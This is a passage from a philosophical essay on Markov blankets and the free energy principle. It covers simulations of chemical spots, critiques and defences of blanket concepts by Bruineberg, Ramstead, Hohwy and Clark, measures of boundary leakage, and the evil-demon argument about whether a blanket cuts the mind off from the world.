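A band about one spot radius thick therefore works as a blanket, at least for these averages. This supports the defenders of the free energy principle who expect blankets of finite thickness in systems with short-range interactions. But the discs also have such blankets, and theirs are thinner. The screening comes from diffusion, which links nearby points more strongly than distant ones, and would occur around almost any patch of the field. Only the extra thickness that a spot's blanket needs, about 8 pixels, is specific to spots.

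### A free energy without inference

A blanket is only one of the conditions for treating a system as an agent that infers the states outside it. Researchers sometimes also cite a free energy that behaves sensibly, so Pearson calculated one to test how strong that evidence is. In the generative model, the exterior is the hidden state and the flux is the observation. Pearson fitted the prior and the observation probabilities to the simulation data. The belief about the exterior was a normal distribution whose mean depended on the spot's interior, following Friston's idea that internal states encode beliefs about external ones.

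The result looked like a life cycle. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose as a spot approached division, dropped when the spot split, and rose again in the daughters. But Pearson supplied the interior, the exterior and the beliefs, none of which has a term in the two equations.

The free energy was an indirect measure of ordinary chemistry. The typical gap between the belief and the model's posterior was only 0.010 nats, so the free energy was almost exactly the surprise of the flux, or how unusual a spot's flux was compared with that of other spots. The U that flows into a spot must equal the U that the reaction consumes there minus the amount the feed supplies. Across individual spots, this inflow had a correlation of 0.99 with the total reaction rate. Because the free energy is computed from the flux, its average curve over the life cycle also followed the total reaction rate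 closely. The squared difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, a much cruder measure that needs no model or belief, gave nearly the same curve (a correlation of 0.93).

Pearson argues that a fit counts as evidence only if it could have failed. One can find a well-behaved free energy for almost any smooth system, so finding one is weak evidence. The independence test could have failed, and it did fail at the spots' own boundaries.

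### How far the test reaches

The interior and exterior states were averages, not the full fields. Averaging each side separately cannot add information about the other, so the averages cannot have created the dependence, provided the outlines do not depend on them. This argument does not cover the choice of boundary variables, and a richer description of the thin boundary might screen the interior from the exterior better than flux or concentration did.

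Pearson also conditioned on the boundary at a single instant. As the one-way chain showed, conditioning on a boundary's whole history can make its two sides independent even when conditioning on its present state does not, but nobody has tested this on the spots. The theory also assumes dynamics with random noise, while the Gray–Scott equations are deterministic. The test instead takes its probabilities from variation among spots in a chaotic field, which assumes, without proof, that a long run samples the field's steady state fairly. The simulation covers one setting of F and k. Pearson therefore claims only that a thin blanket at the spot's edge fails, not that the spots have no blanket at all.

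### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Whether the spots have blankets also depends on what one means by the term. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish two concepts. A *Pearl blanket* is a Markov blanket as Pearl defined it, a set of variables in a probabilistic model. Scientists use it to simplify calculations. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a boundary in the world, which separates an organism from its surroundings whether or not anyone models it. They complain that the literature on the free energy principle moves from one to the other without argument. The success of Pearl's mathematics does not support claims about where an organism or a mind ends, which need further premises.

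One of their examples is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick when a doctor's hammer strikes the knee, and also when the patient's brain sends a command to kick. In a graph of these causes, the hammer and the command both point to the spinal neurons. If the command is the internal state, its Markov blanket includes the hammer, because the hammer is another parent of the command's child, the spinal neurons. This makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary. Adding the tendon to the graph, between the hammer and the neurons, replaces the hammer with the tendon in the blanket, even though the patient is the same and only the model's level of detail has changed.

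Bruineberg and colleagues make a similar objection to a simulation in Friston's 2013 paper, which many later authors cite as showing that blankets form spontaneously. Particles drift in a "primordial soup" under short-range forces until they clump together. Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and traced their parents, children and co-parents. On a plot, these surround the eight like a cell membrane. But Friston chose the number eight, and he chose to count electrochemical influences but not the Newtonian forces between the same particles. In a dense clump with short-range forces, the neighbours of any central group will form a ring around it.

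Pearson's spots show that the two concepts can differ widely. Each spot has a physical edge, but neither the flux nor the concentration there is a Pearl blanket for its interior. The band that screens off the interior doesn't correspond to any physical edge.

Some defenders reject the charge that they confuse map and territory. In *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, Kiefer and Hohwy argue that Markov blankets can legitimately be used to describe the boundaries of organisms. They rely on a form of structural realism, roughly the view that the structure of a successful model can correspond to real structure in the world. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz accept the distinction between map and territory but think that a sharp split leaves out intermediate cases. They place interpretations on a continuum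 from useful description to claim about reality. That seems right about practice, since a scientist who gets good predictions from a boundary has some reason to think it is real. But the scientist still has to show that the independence holds for the particular system.

### The "Markov blanket trick"

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) go further in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, arguing that the free energy principle merely uses the blanket formalism to extend Bayesian inference to every domain. Once someone has drawn a blanket around a thing, they can use the mathematics to describe whatever is inside as inferring whatever is outside. They also argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

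Pearson's experiment partly supports the charge. The empty discs had good blankets, and the spots had a well-behaved free energy although their equations describe no inference. But the claim that a *particular* set of variables is a blanket can be refuted, as it was for flux. Pearson kept flux as the main boundary variable after it failed, because switching to whichever variable screened best would have been a version of the trick.

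In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) replies that Raja and colleagues' argument is valid but has a flawed premise, and that newer work answers their worries. Part of the reply concerns "soft" blankets, which only approximately screen off internal states from external ones, and a "blanket index" that measures how close a system comes to having an exact blanket. A theory of soft blankets doesn't have to exclude a system because of a small leftover dependence between them.

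Flux and edge concentration are too poor to count even as soft blankets for the spots. The thick band easily qualifies, but it also qualifies for an empty disc. Relaxing the definition therefore helps to show that the principle applies to everything, but it makes blankets less useful for deciding what counts as a thing. Friston's *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors* (2022) discusses whether there is a privileged Markov blanket, a closely related question from the critique by Bruineberg and colleagues.

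### Searching for blankets in data

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) concede that the definition alone cannot select the interesting blankets. Every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment, and the number of possible blankets grows explosively with system size. They therefore add a principle of parsimony, under which good boundaries are those that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

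The labels in Beck and Ramstead's algorithm (object, boundary or environment) can change over time, so it allows for flames, which critics had cited as things without Markov blankets because their material is always changing. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each simulated system and kept the run that best balanced fit and simplicity.

On a burning fuse, the best runs labelled the reaction zone as the object, its front and back as the boundary, and the rest of the fuse as the environment. The object disappeared when the flame went out. Some lower-scoring runs instead picked out the burned part of the fuse. On Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum to one another, an older method always chose the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. Balls then belonged to the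 boundary only at the instant they collided, so it was empty most of the time. In another common solution, the still balls were the boundary, the balls swinging on one side were the object, and those swinging on the other side were the environment.

The algorithm also analysed a simulated cell made of particles that attract and repel one another. It could use up to 11 objects but used five: a disordered state, a simple and a more complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. The two membranes are the same structure at different stages of development.

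These labels often match what a person would see, but they do not always mark the edge of a thing. The Lorenz system is a single point that moves chaotically between two loops. The algorithm labelled the point "object" on one loop, "environment" on the other, and "boundary" in the passage between them. These labels sensibly divide the point's behaviour into phases, but the point has no inside or outside.

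In the fuse, the environment's variable followed the flame's position, while the internal variable mainly followed the heat released. An observer looking for internal states that track the outside world would have found that the environment's variable was the better tracker. Beck and Ramstead call this unexpected and connect it to the symmetry of blankets, which separate two sides without determining which is the agent.

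They also admit that the present version cannot be relied on for prediction, because it treats the dynamics as linear and the boundary's movement as independent of everything else. They do not claim that their objects have special metaphysical status, and they say a good label is one that helps with prediction, generalisation and data compression. That is close to what Bruineberg and colleagues recommend, since it makes the blanket part of a useful model.

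### Measuring how much leaks through

One can also take a proposed boundary and measure how badly it leaks. In 2022 the mathematician Andrew Critch proposed two measures for a system with the interface used throughout this subject, in which e is the external state, s the sensory state, a the active state and m the internal state. A prime marks the value at the next step:

infiltration = average over time of I(m′, a′; e | m, s, a)

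exfiltration = average over time of I(s′, e′; m | s, a, e)

Infiltration is the information that the outside provides about the agent's next internal and active states, beyond what the agent's internal state and boundary already provide. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. If infiltration is zero, a rule that uses only the agent's internal state and boundary can predict the agent's next step as well as any rule that also uses the outside.

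Suppose the external state is 0 or 1 at random at each step and is independent of the sensor's present reading. The internal state copies the sensor 90% of the time, but 10% of the time a leak makes it copy the external state directly. Infiltration is then 0.052 bits per step, and it would be zero without the leak.

These measures concern influence from one step to the next, which differs from independence at an instant. Over a short time step, the one-way chain leaks nothing, although its two ends are dependent given the present state of the middle. In the system of Da Costa and colleagues, e and m influence each other directly, so there is leakage in both directions even though e and m are exactly independent given b.

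A low leakage score would not distinguish a spot from an empty disc. The chemicals diffuse only a few pixels in one time unit, so a band thicker than that should stop most leaks around either. Critch's definition of a living system therefore also requires the system to make decisions that keep it going, including its boundary and the decision-making itself. A spot's reaction rebuilds the spot from fresh U, whereas nothing maintains the edge of a disc drawn on the background. Calling the reaction a decision would be a stretch, but the spot does maintain itself, and the leakage score does not detect that difference.

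The scores also depend on what happens during the measurement. If the external state in the example never changed, knowing it would add no information, and infiltration would be zero even though the leak was still there. To find the leak, an experimenter has to vary the external state deliberately, much as the agent in the coin worlds had to press "hold" to discover which world it was in.

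## A brain deceived by a demon: does a blanket cut a mind off from the world?

The chemical spots had no thin blanket, and nobody has shown that a brain has an exact one. Suppose that a brain does have one, made up of the signals coming in from the sense organs and the commands going out to the muscles. Some philosophers think that such a blanket would cut the mind off from the world, and others deny it. Both sides use a thought experiment from the seventeenth century, in which René Descartes imagined an evil demon that causes all of a person's experiences. In modern versions, a scientist keeps a brain in a vat and feeds it signals from a computer.

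### What the demon has to do

The demon removes the world, reads every command that the brain sends out, and returns the signals that the world would have returned. A recording of such signals would not be enough, because the person might turn left where the recording turns right.

The factorisation that made an agent's record a blanket also explains why the agent can't detect a demon that responds correctly. One group of factors contained the external states, and the other, g, contained the agent's memory m. Summing the first group over all possible histories of the external states gives W(o, a), the probability that the world returns the observations o to the actions a. The probability of everything on the agent's side is then

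p(o, a, m) = W(o, a) × g(m, o, a).

The demon has external states of its own, but it leaves W and g unchanged. Every sequence of observations, actions and memories therefore has the same probability in both worlds. As with the lamp in the sealed room, no evidence changes the odds between the two hypotheses. For a brain, o has to include everything that gets in, such as sugar and oxygen in the blood as well as light and sound.

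A demon this good cannot be simple, because it must distinguish any two histories after which the world would respond differently to some course of action. In the toy world where a coin lies under glass and "hold" keeps it still, the demon must remember which side it last showed. If it were in the same state after heads as after tails, it would respond to "hold" the same way both times, whereas the real coin would show heads again after heads and tails again after tails. In the W-maze, the demon would have to track which corridor the agent is in and which side has the next reward. It could leave out only what affects no observation, such as the lamp.

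### A footprint in the snow

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thinks the demon reveals something important about minds. In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), he assumes that all a brain does is minimise its long-run average error in predicting its own sensory input, and asks what follows.

Someone sees a footprint in the snow outside their window and decides that the best explanation is a burglar. The burglar explains the footprint, which is in turn the evidence for the burglar. The philosopher Carl Hempel called such explanations *self-evidencing*, and they are usually harmless. But if a neighbour suggests that hoaxers made the footprint, the person can't use the belief in a burglar to rule this out, because that belief rests on the footprint. Hohwy calls the resulting limit an *evidentiary boundary*. The footprint and the hypothesis lie on one side of it, and whatever made the footprint lies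 on the other.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the boundary works. Suppose the probability of a burglar was 1% beforehand and the probability of hoaxers was 0.1%. Either would leave a footprint half the time, and if neither came, a footprint would appear one time in a thousand. Seeing the footprint raises the probability of a burglar to 77% and of hoaxers to 7.7%. A burglar is still ten times as likely as hoaxers, and only further evidence, such as a broken lock, could change that ratio.

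Hohwy argues that the brain can have no further evidence for its sensory input as a whole, because that evidence would have to reach the brain without passing through the senses. The brain knows the world only as the inferred cause of its input. The mind therefore lies within the boundary, which runs from the sense organs to the places, mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions turn into movement. The rest of the body lies outside, as do other people and objects. Hohwy accepts that this view entails scepticism, and thinks that anyone who rejects the scepticism must also reject the Bayesian account of the brain. His later book, *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026), bases an account of what it is to be a human individual on self-evidencing.

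The argument has two weak steps. The first is from the demon to scepticism. In a later paper, Hohwy says that no perceptual belief is ever justified, because the evidence cannot rule out that it is false. Bayes' rule does not require the evidence to rule this out. Someone who starts out thinking the demon a million times less likely than the ordinary world will still think so after a lifetime of experience, and can be nearly certain of having arms. A sceptic will ask what justifies those odds, and the person's observations cannot justify them. So part of the justification for perceptual beliefs has to come from the prior, but this does not show that they have no justification.

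The second weak step is to conclude from the demon that the mind ends at the boundary of the brain. The demon could take over at the skin instead of the sense organs, or at the walls of the person's house, without changing the probabilities of the person's observations. The thought experiment works at any boundary, so it gives no reason to prefer the one around the brain.

### How the agent moves the demon

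Many philosophers think such puzzles come from treating the mind as a passive receiver of signals. Hohwy (2017), in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, asks whether action can resolve the puzzles.

He begins with a puzzle that Hans Reichenbach published in 1938. An observer lives inside a cube with translucent walls. Five birds outside cast shadows on one wall, and mirrors cast a second set of shadows on another, so the observer sees ten shadows. Reichenbach thought that the observer could infer a common cause outside the cube, because the two sets always move together. Elliott Sober objected that this assumes in advance that a common cause is more likely than a coincidence. An observer who can act is in a better position, because they can try holding one set of shadows still. If the other set keeps moving, the first does not drive the second, which is some evidence that both have a common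 cause. But the demon is also a common cause, and it would produce the same result.

Action does change the relation between the two parties. In active inference, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes then make the prediction come true. Under the demon there is no arm, so the demon has to change its own states until it can send those sensations. The agent drives the demon as much as the demon drives the agent. Hohwy compares them to two pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens described in the seventeenth century, which come to swing in step when they hang from the same beam. A demon that refused to cooperate would leave the agent with growing prediction errors, and under the free energy principle the agent would eventually perish. (Hohwy sets aside demons that guess every action by luck or foresee it from perfect knowledge.)

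Hohwy argues that the deceived agent therefore still gets something right. We can replace each name in the agent's beliefs with a description of what the thing does. An "arm" becomes whatever tends to go up when friends are near and is harder to raise with something heavy on it. An arm fits that description in the ordinary world, and some part of the demon's machinery fits it in the demon's world. The agent doesn't know about the demon's motives, but people in the ordinary world may never discover some of that world's laws either.

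The demands on the demon's memory support this argument, because the demon has to preserve every difference that could show up in an observation. But the agent need not know all of this structure. The light-seeking vehicle reduced its errors almost to zero by acting, although its model contained no lamp. An agent that succeeds in minimising prediction error is guaranteed to know only the regularities that its model makes predictions about.

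The demon hypothesis and the real-world hypothesis also predict exactly the same coupling between the agent and whatever is outside it, so the coupling is no evidence against the demon. Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli, whose argument Hohwy discusses, point out that anyone who kept a brain running in a vat would need to give it something that works like a body, in surroundings where the brain could regulate itself. They conclude that the mind is not in the brain alone and that the sceptical scenario undermines itself. They are right about what the brain would need, since it could not think without a blood supply. But Hohwy replies that knowing there must be some body-like cause does not tell the agent which one it has, and the sceptical argument requires only this uncertainty.

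### Canes, caterpillars and notebooks

Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, grants that a person could not tell from the inside whether they were in a vat, but denies that this has any bearing on where the mind ends. In his view, living things have many nested blankets, from those of single cells to that of the whole animal, and these blankets change. When a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, no single boundary lasts through the change, but the animal survives. A blind person's cane is part of their perceptual apparatus while they are using it, but becomes an object to look for when they lose it.

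The dispute with Hohwy centres on a thought experiment by Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook to find his way to a museum, and argued that the notes are part of his memory because they do for him what stored memories do for other people. Hohwy has three objections. First, the notebook does not take part in the brain's exchange of predictions and errors. Second, the organism without its notebook is most likely what keeps prediction error low over the long run. Third, if the notebook were part of Otto's mind, it would be both something his mind represents and part of that mind, which would give us two overlapping agents.

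Clark answers the first objection with the example of birds that swallow stones to grind their food. The stones do nothing on their own, but they belong to the digestive process, so a part of a system need not work like the whole. An animal can also persist over the long run without a permanent boundary, as the caterpillar does. Clark sees no harm in overlapping boundaries, because he thinks of an agent as a process that keeps rebuilding its own boundary.

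The cane example involves two Markov blankets. The history of everything that happens at the person's skin separates the person from the world, and the history of everything that happens at the surface of the cane and the rest of the skin separates the person with the cane from the world. The definition of a Markov blanket does not rank them, which counts against Hohwy's use of the blanket to fix the edge of the mind. It doesn't support Clark's positive claim either, because that claim rests on the similarity between Otto's notes and ordinary memory, which doesn't depend on Markov blankets.

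Clark himself gives an example where the blanket doesn't settle what belongs to the mind. In a 2010 experiment, Havas and colleagues found that people read emotional sentences more slowly after Botox injections had stiffened their faces. Facial movement evidently affects how people understand such sentences, but it could be part of understanding or merely one of its inputs. Asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket restates that question without answering it.

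Facchin generalises the point in *Extended predictive minds*, arguing that blankets neither decide whether the mind extends into the environment nor help us to decide. If the mind is by definition whatever a blanket encloses, the claim that the mind is internal becomes "vacuously true", because it holds even when the blanket encloses a notebook. Menary and Gillett (2022) reach a similar verdict in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, both for blankets as modelling tools and for blankets as physical boundaries. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* argues instead that blankets supply precise criteria without begging the question, and that the mind's boundary is nested and sometimes includes things in the environment. The cane example shows that, besides independence, such criteria would need a reason for choosing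 one of several equally good blankets.

Clark also points out that the demon leaves all the facts that interest him in place. A person in a vat can still count on simulated fingers and rely on notes stuck to a simulated wall. Clark and Chalmers have gone further, suggesting that the fingers are real, with an unusual physics underneath. On that view, the demon has not deceived anyone about fingers. Hohwy comes close to this view by describing things in terms of their roles, but he allows that arms and demonic substitutes could differ in a way that no evidence could reveal.

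### A model that the organism enacts

Another reply disputes the view, held by Hohwy and others, that the generative model is something like a map in the brain, which resembles the world in structure and can be wrong about it. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, say that this view confuses two probability distributions. The first is the belief about external states, written b(s) in the formula for free energy, which internal states encode. The second is the generative model, which they say no state of the brain encodes. The organism *enacts* its model by behaving in ways that keep it in the states typical of its kind. The model serves to control action more than to depict the world. For example, when someone moves a hand, there is no hand movement for the brain to copy until the person makes it.

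This is a good description of the light-seeking vehicle, whose model predicted that its wheels would match its sensors and which then made the prediction true. It is also a reason not to imagine a mind that looks at pictures on the inside of its blanket. Hohwy rejects that idea too. On his account, the model determines what a person perceives without anyone inside the head perceiving the model.

However, it goes too far as a general claim about active inference. An agent built with pymdp stores its model in memory, and the mathematics of free energy allows a brain to do something similar, for instance in the strengths of its connections. Experiments would have to show whether a given animal does this.

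The enactive reading doesn't rule out the demon either. Ramstead and colleagues themselves say that an organism has no direct access to the generative process, only to the sensory states of its blanket. Friston writes in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that it looks as if the brain makes sense of its inputs "despite never having direct access" to the structures that generate them. If the whole organism enacts the model, the demon only has to supply the inputs at the organism's surface.

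### What independence does not settle

All these arguments assume that internal and external states are independent given the blanket. This independence is compatible with any amount of knowledge about the external states. It holds exactly whether an agent has a broken sensor that gives random readings and learns nothing about where a prize is hidden, or has a perfect sensor and learns the prize's exact location.

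Conditional independence also doesn't show that perception is indirect. Suppose a woman looks at her garden through a window. Someone who knew the complete history of the light passing through the pane would learn nothing more about the garden by examining her brain. She still sees the garden, and few people would say that she sees only the pane. The claim that the brain infers the causes of its input may be a reason to call perception indirect, but that claim is separate from conditional independence.

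We can also infer little about causes from statistical independence. In a network where each variable has a single value, let e stand for the world, b for the blanket and m for the brain. The world could affect the brain through the blanket (e → b → m), the brain could affect the world through it (m → b → e), or the blanket could affect both (e ← b → m). In all three arrangements, e and m are independent given b. Observation alone cannot distinguish these arrangements, so an agent has to act to learn which effects are its own. In linear systems, independence does not even rule out direct influence between the two sides, as the example from Da Costa and colleagues showed.

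Words such as "veil", "hidden" and "secluded" can suggest any of three claims, which need separate answers.

| Claim | In the ordinary world | In the demon's world |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not observe external states | true | true |
| The agent cannot know external states | depends on what knowledge requires | the same, and the agent is wrong about what they are made of |
| The agent has no contact with external states | false | false |

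The claim about observation follows from how we describe an agent, because its record contains only observations and actions. The agent can still learn about the world from that record. In the box example, a majority of a hundred readings from the 70% sensor will point to the wrong side less than once in ten thousand times.

Whether that counts as knowledge depends on the standard. If knowledge means a true belief with a reliable link to the fact, the agent knows where the prize is, as long as the box exists and the sensor works. If knowledge means being able to rule out every alternative from the inside, the agent does not know, and changing the boundary would not help. The demon example shows that the agent cannot meet the second standard, but not that we should adopt it.

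The claim about contact is false even on Hohwy's view. Hohwy says that the mind is not causally insulated from the world, and that a complete, "hermetic" insulation would leave a brain with no prediction errors to minimise. When he writes of "throwing away the world", he means only that an explanation of the mind can leave the world out. In terms of the earlier formula, this is right about g, which describes how a brain responds to whatever input arrives, but not about W, which determines what arrives. An account of the brain's workings might therefore omit the railway, but then it could not explain why a person at a station hears a train at noon and not at midnight.
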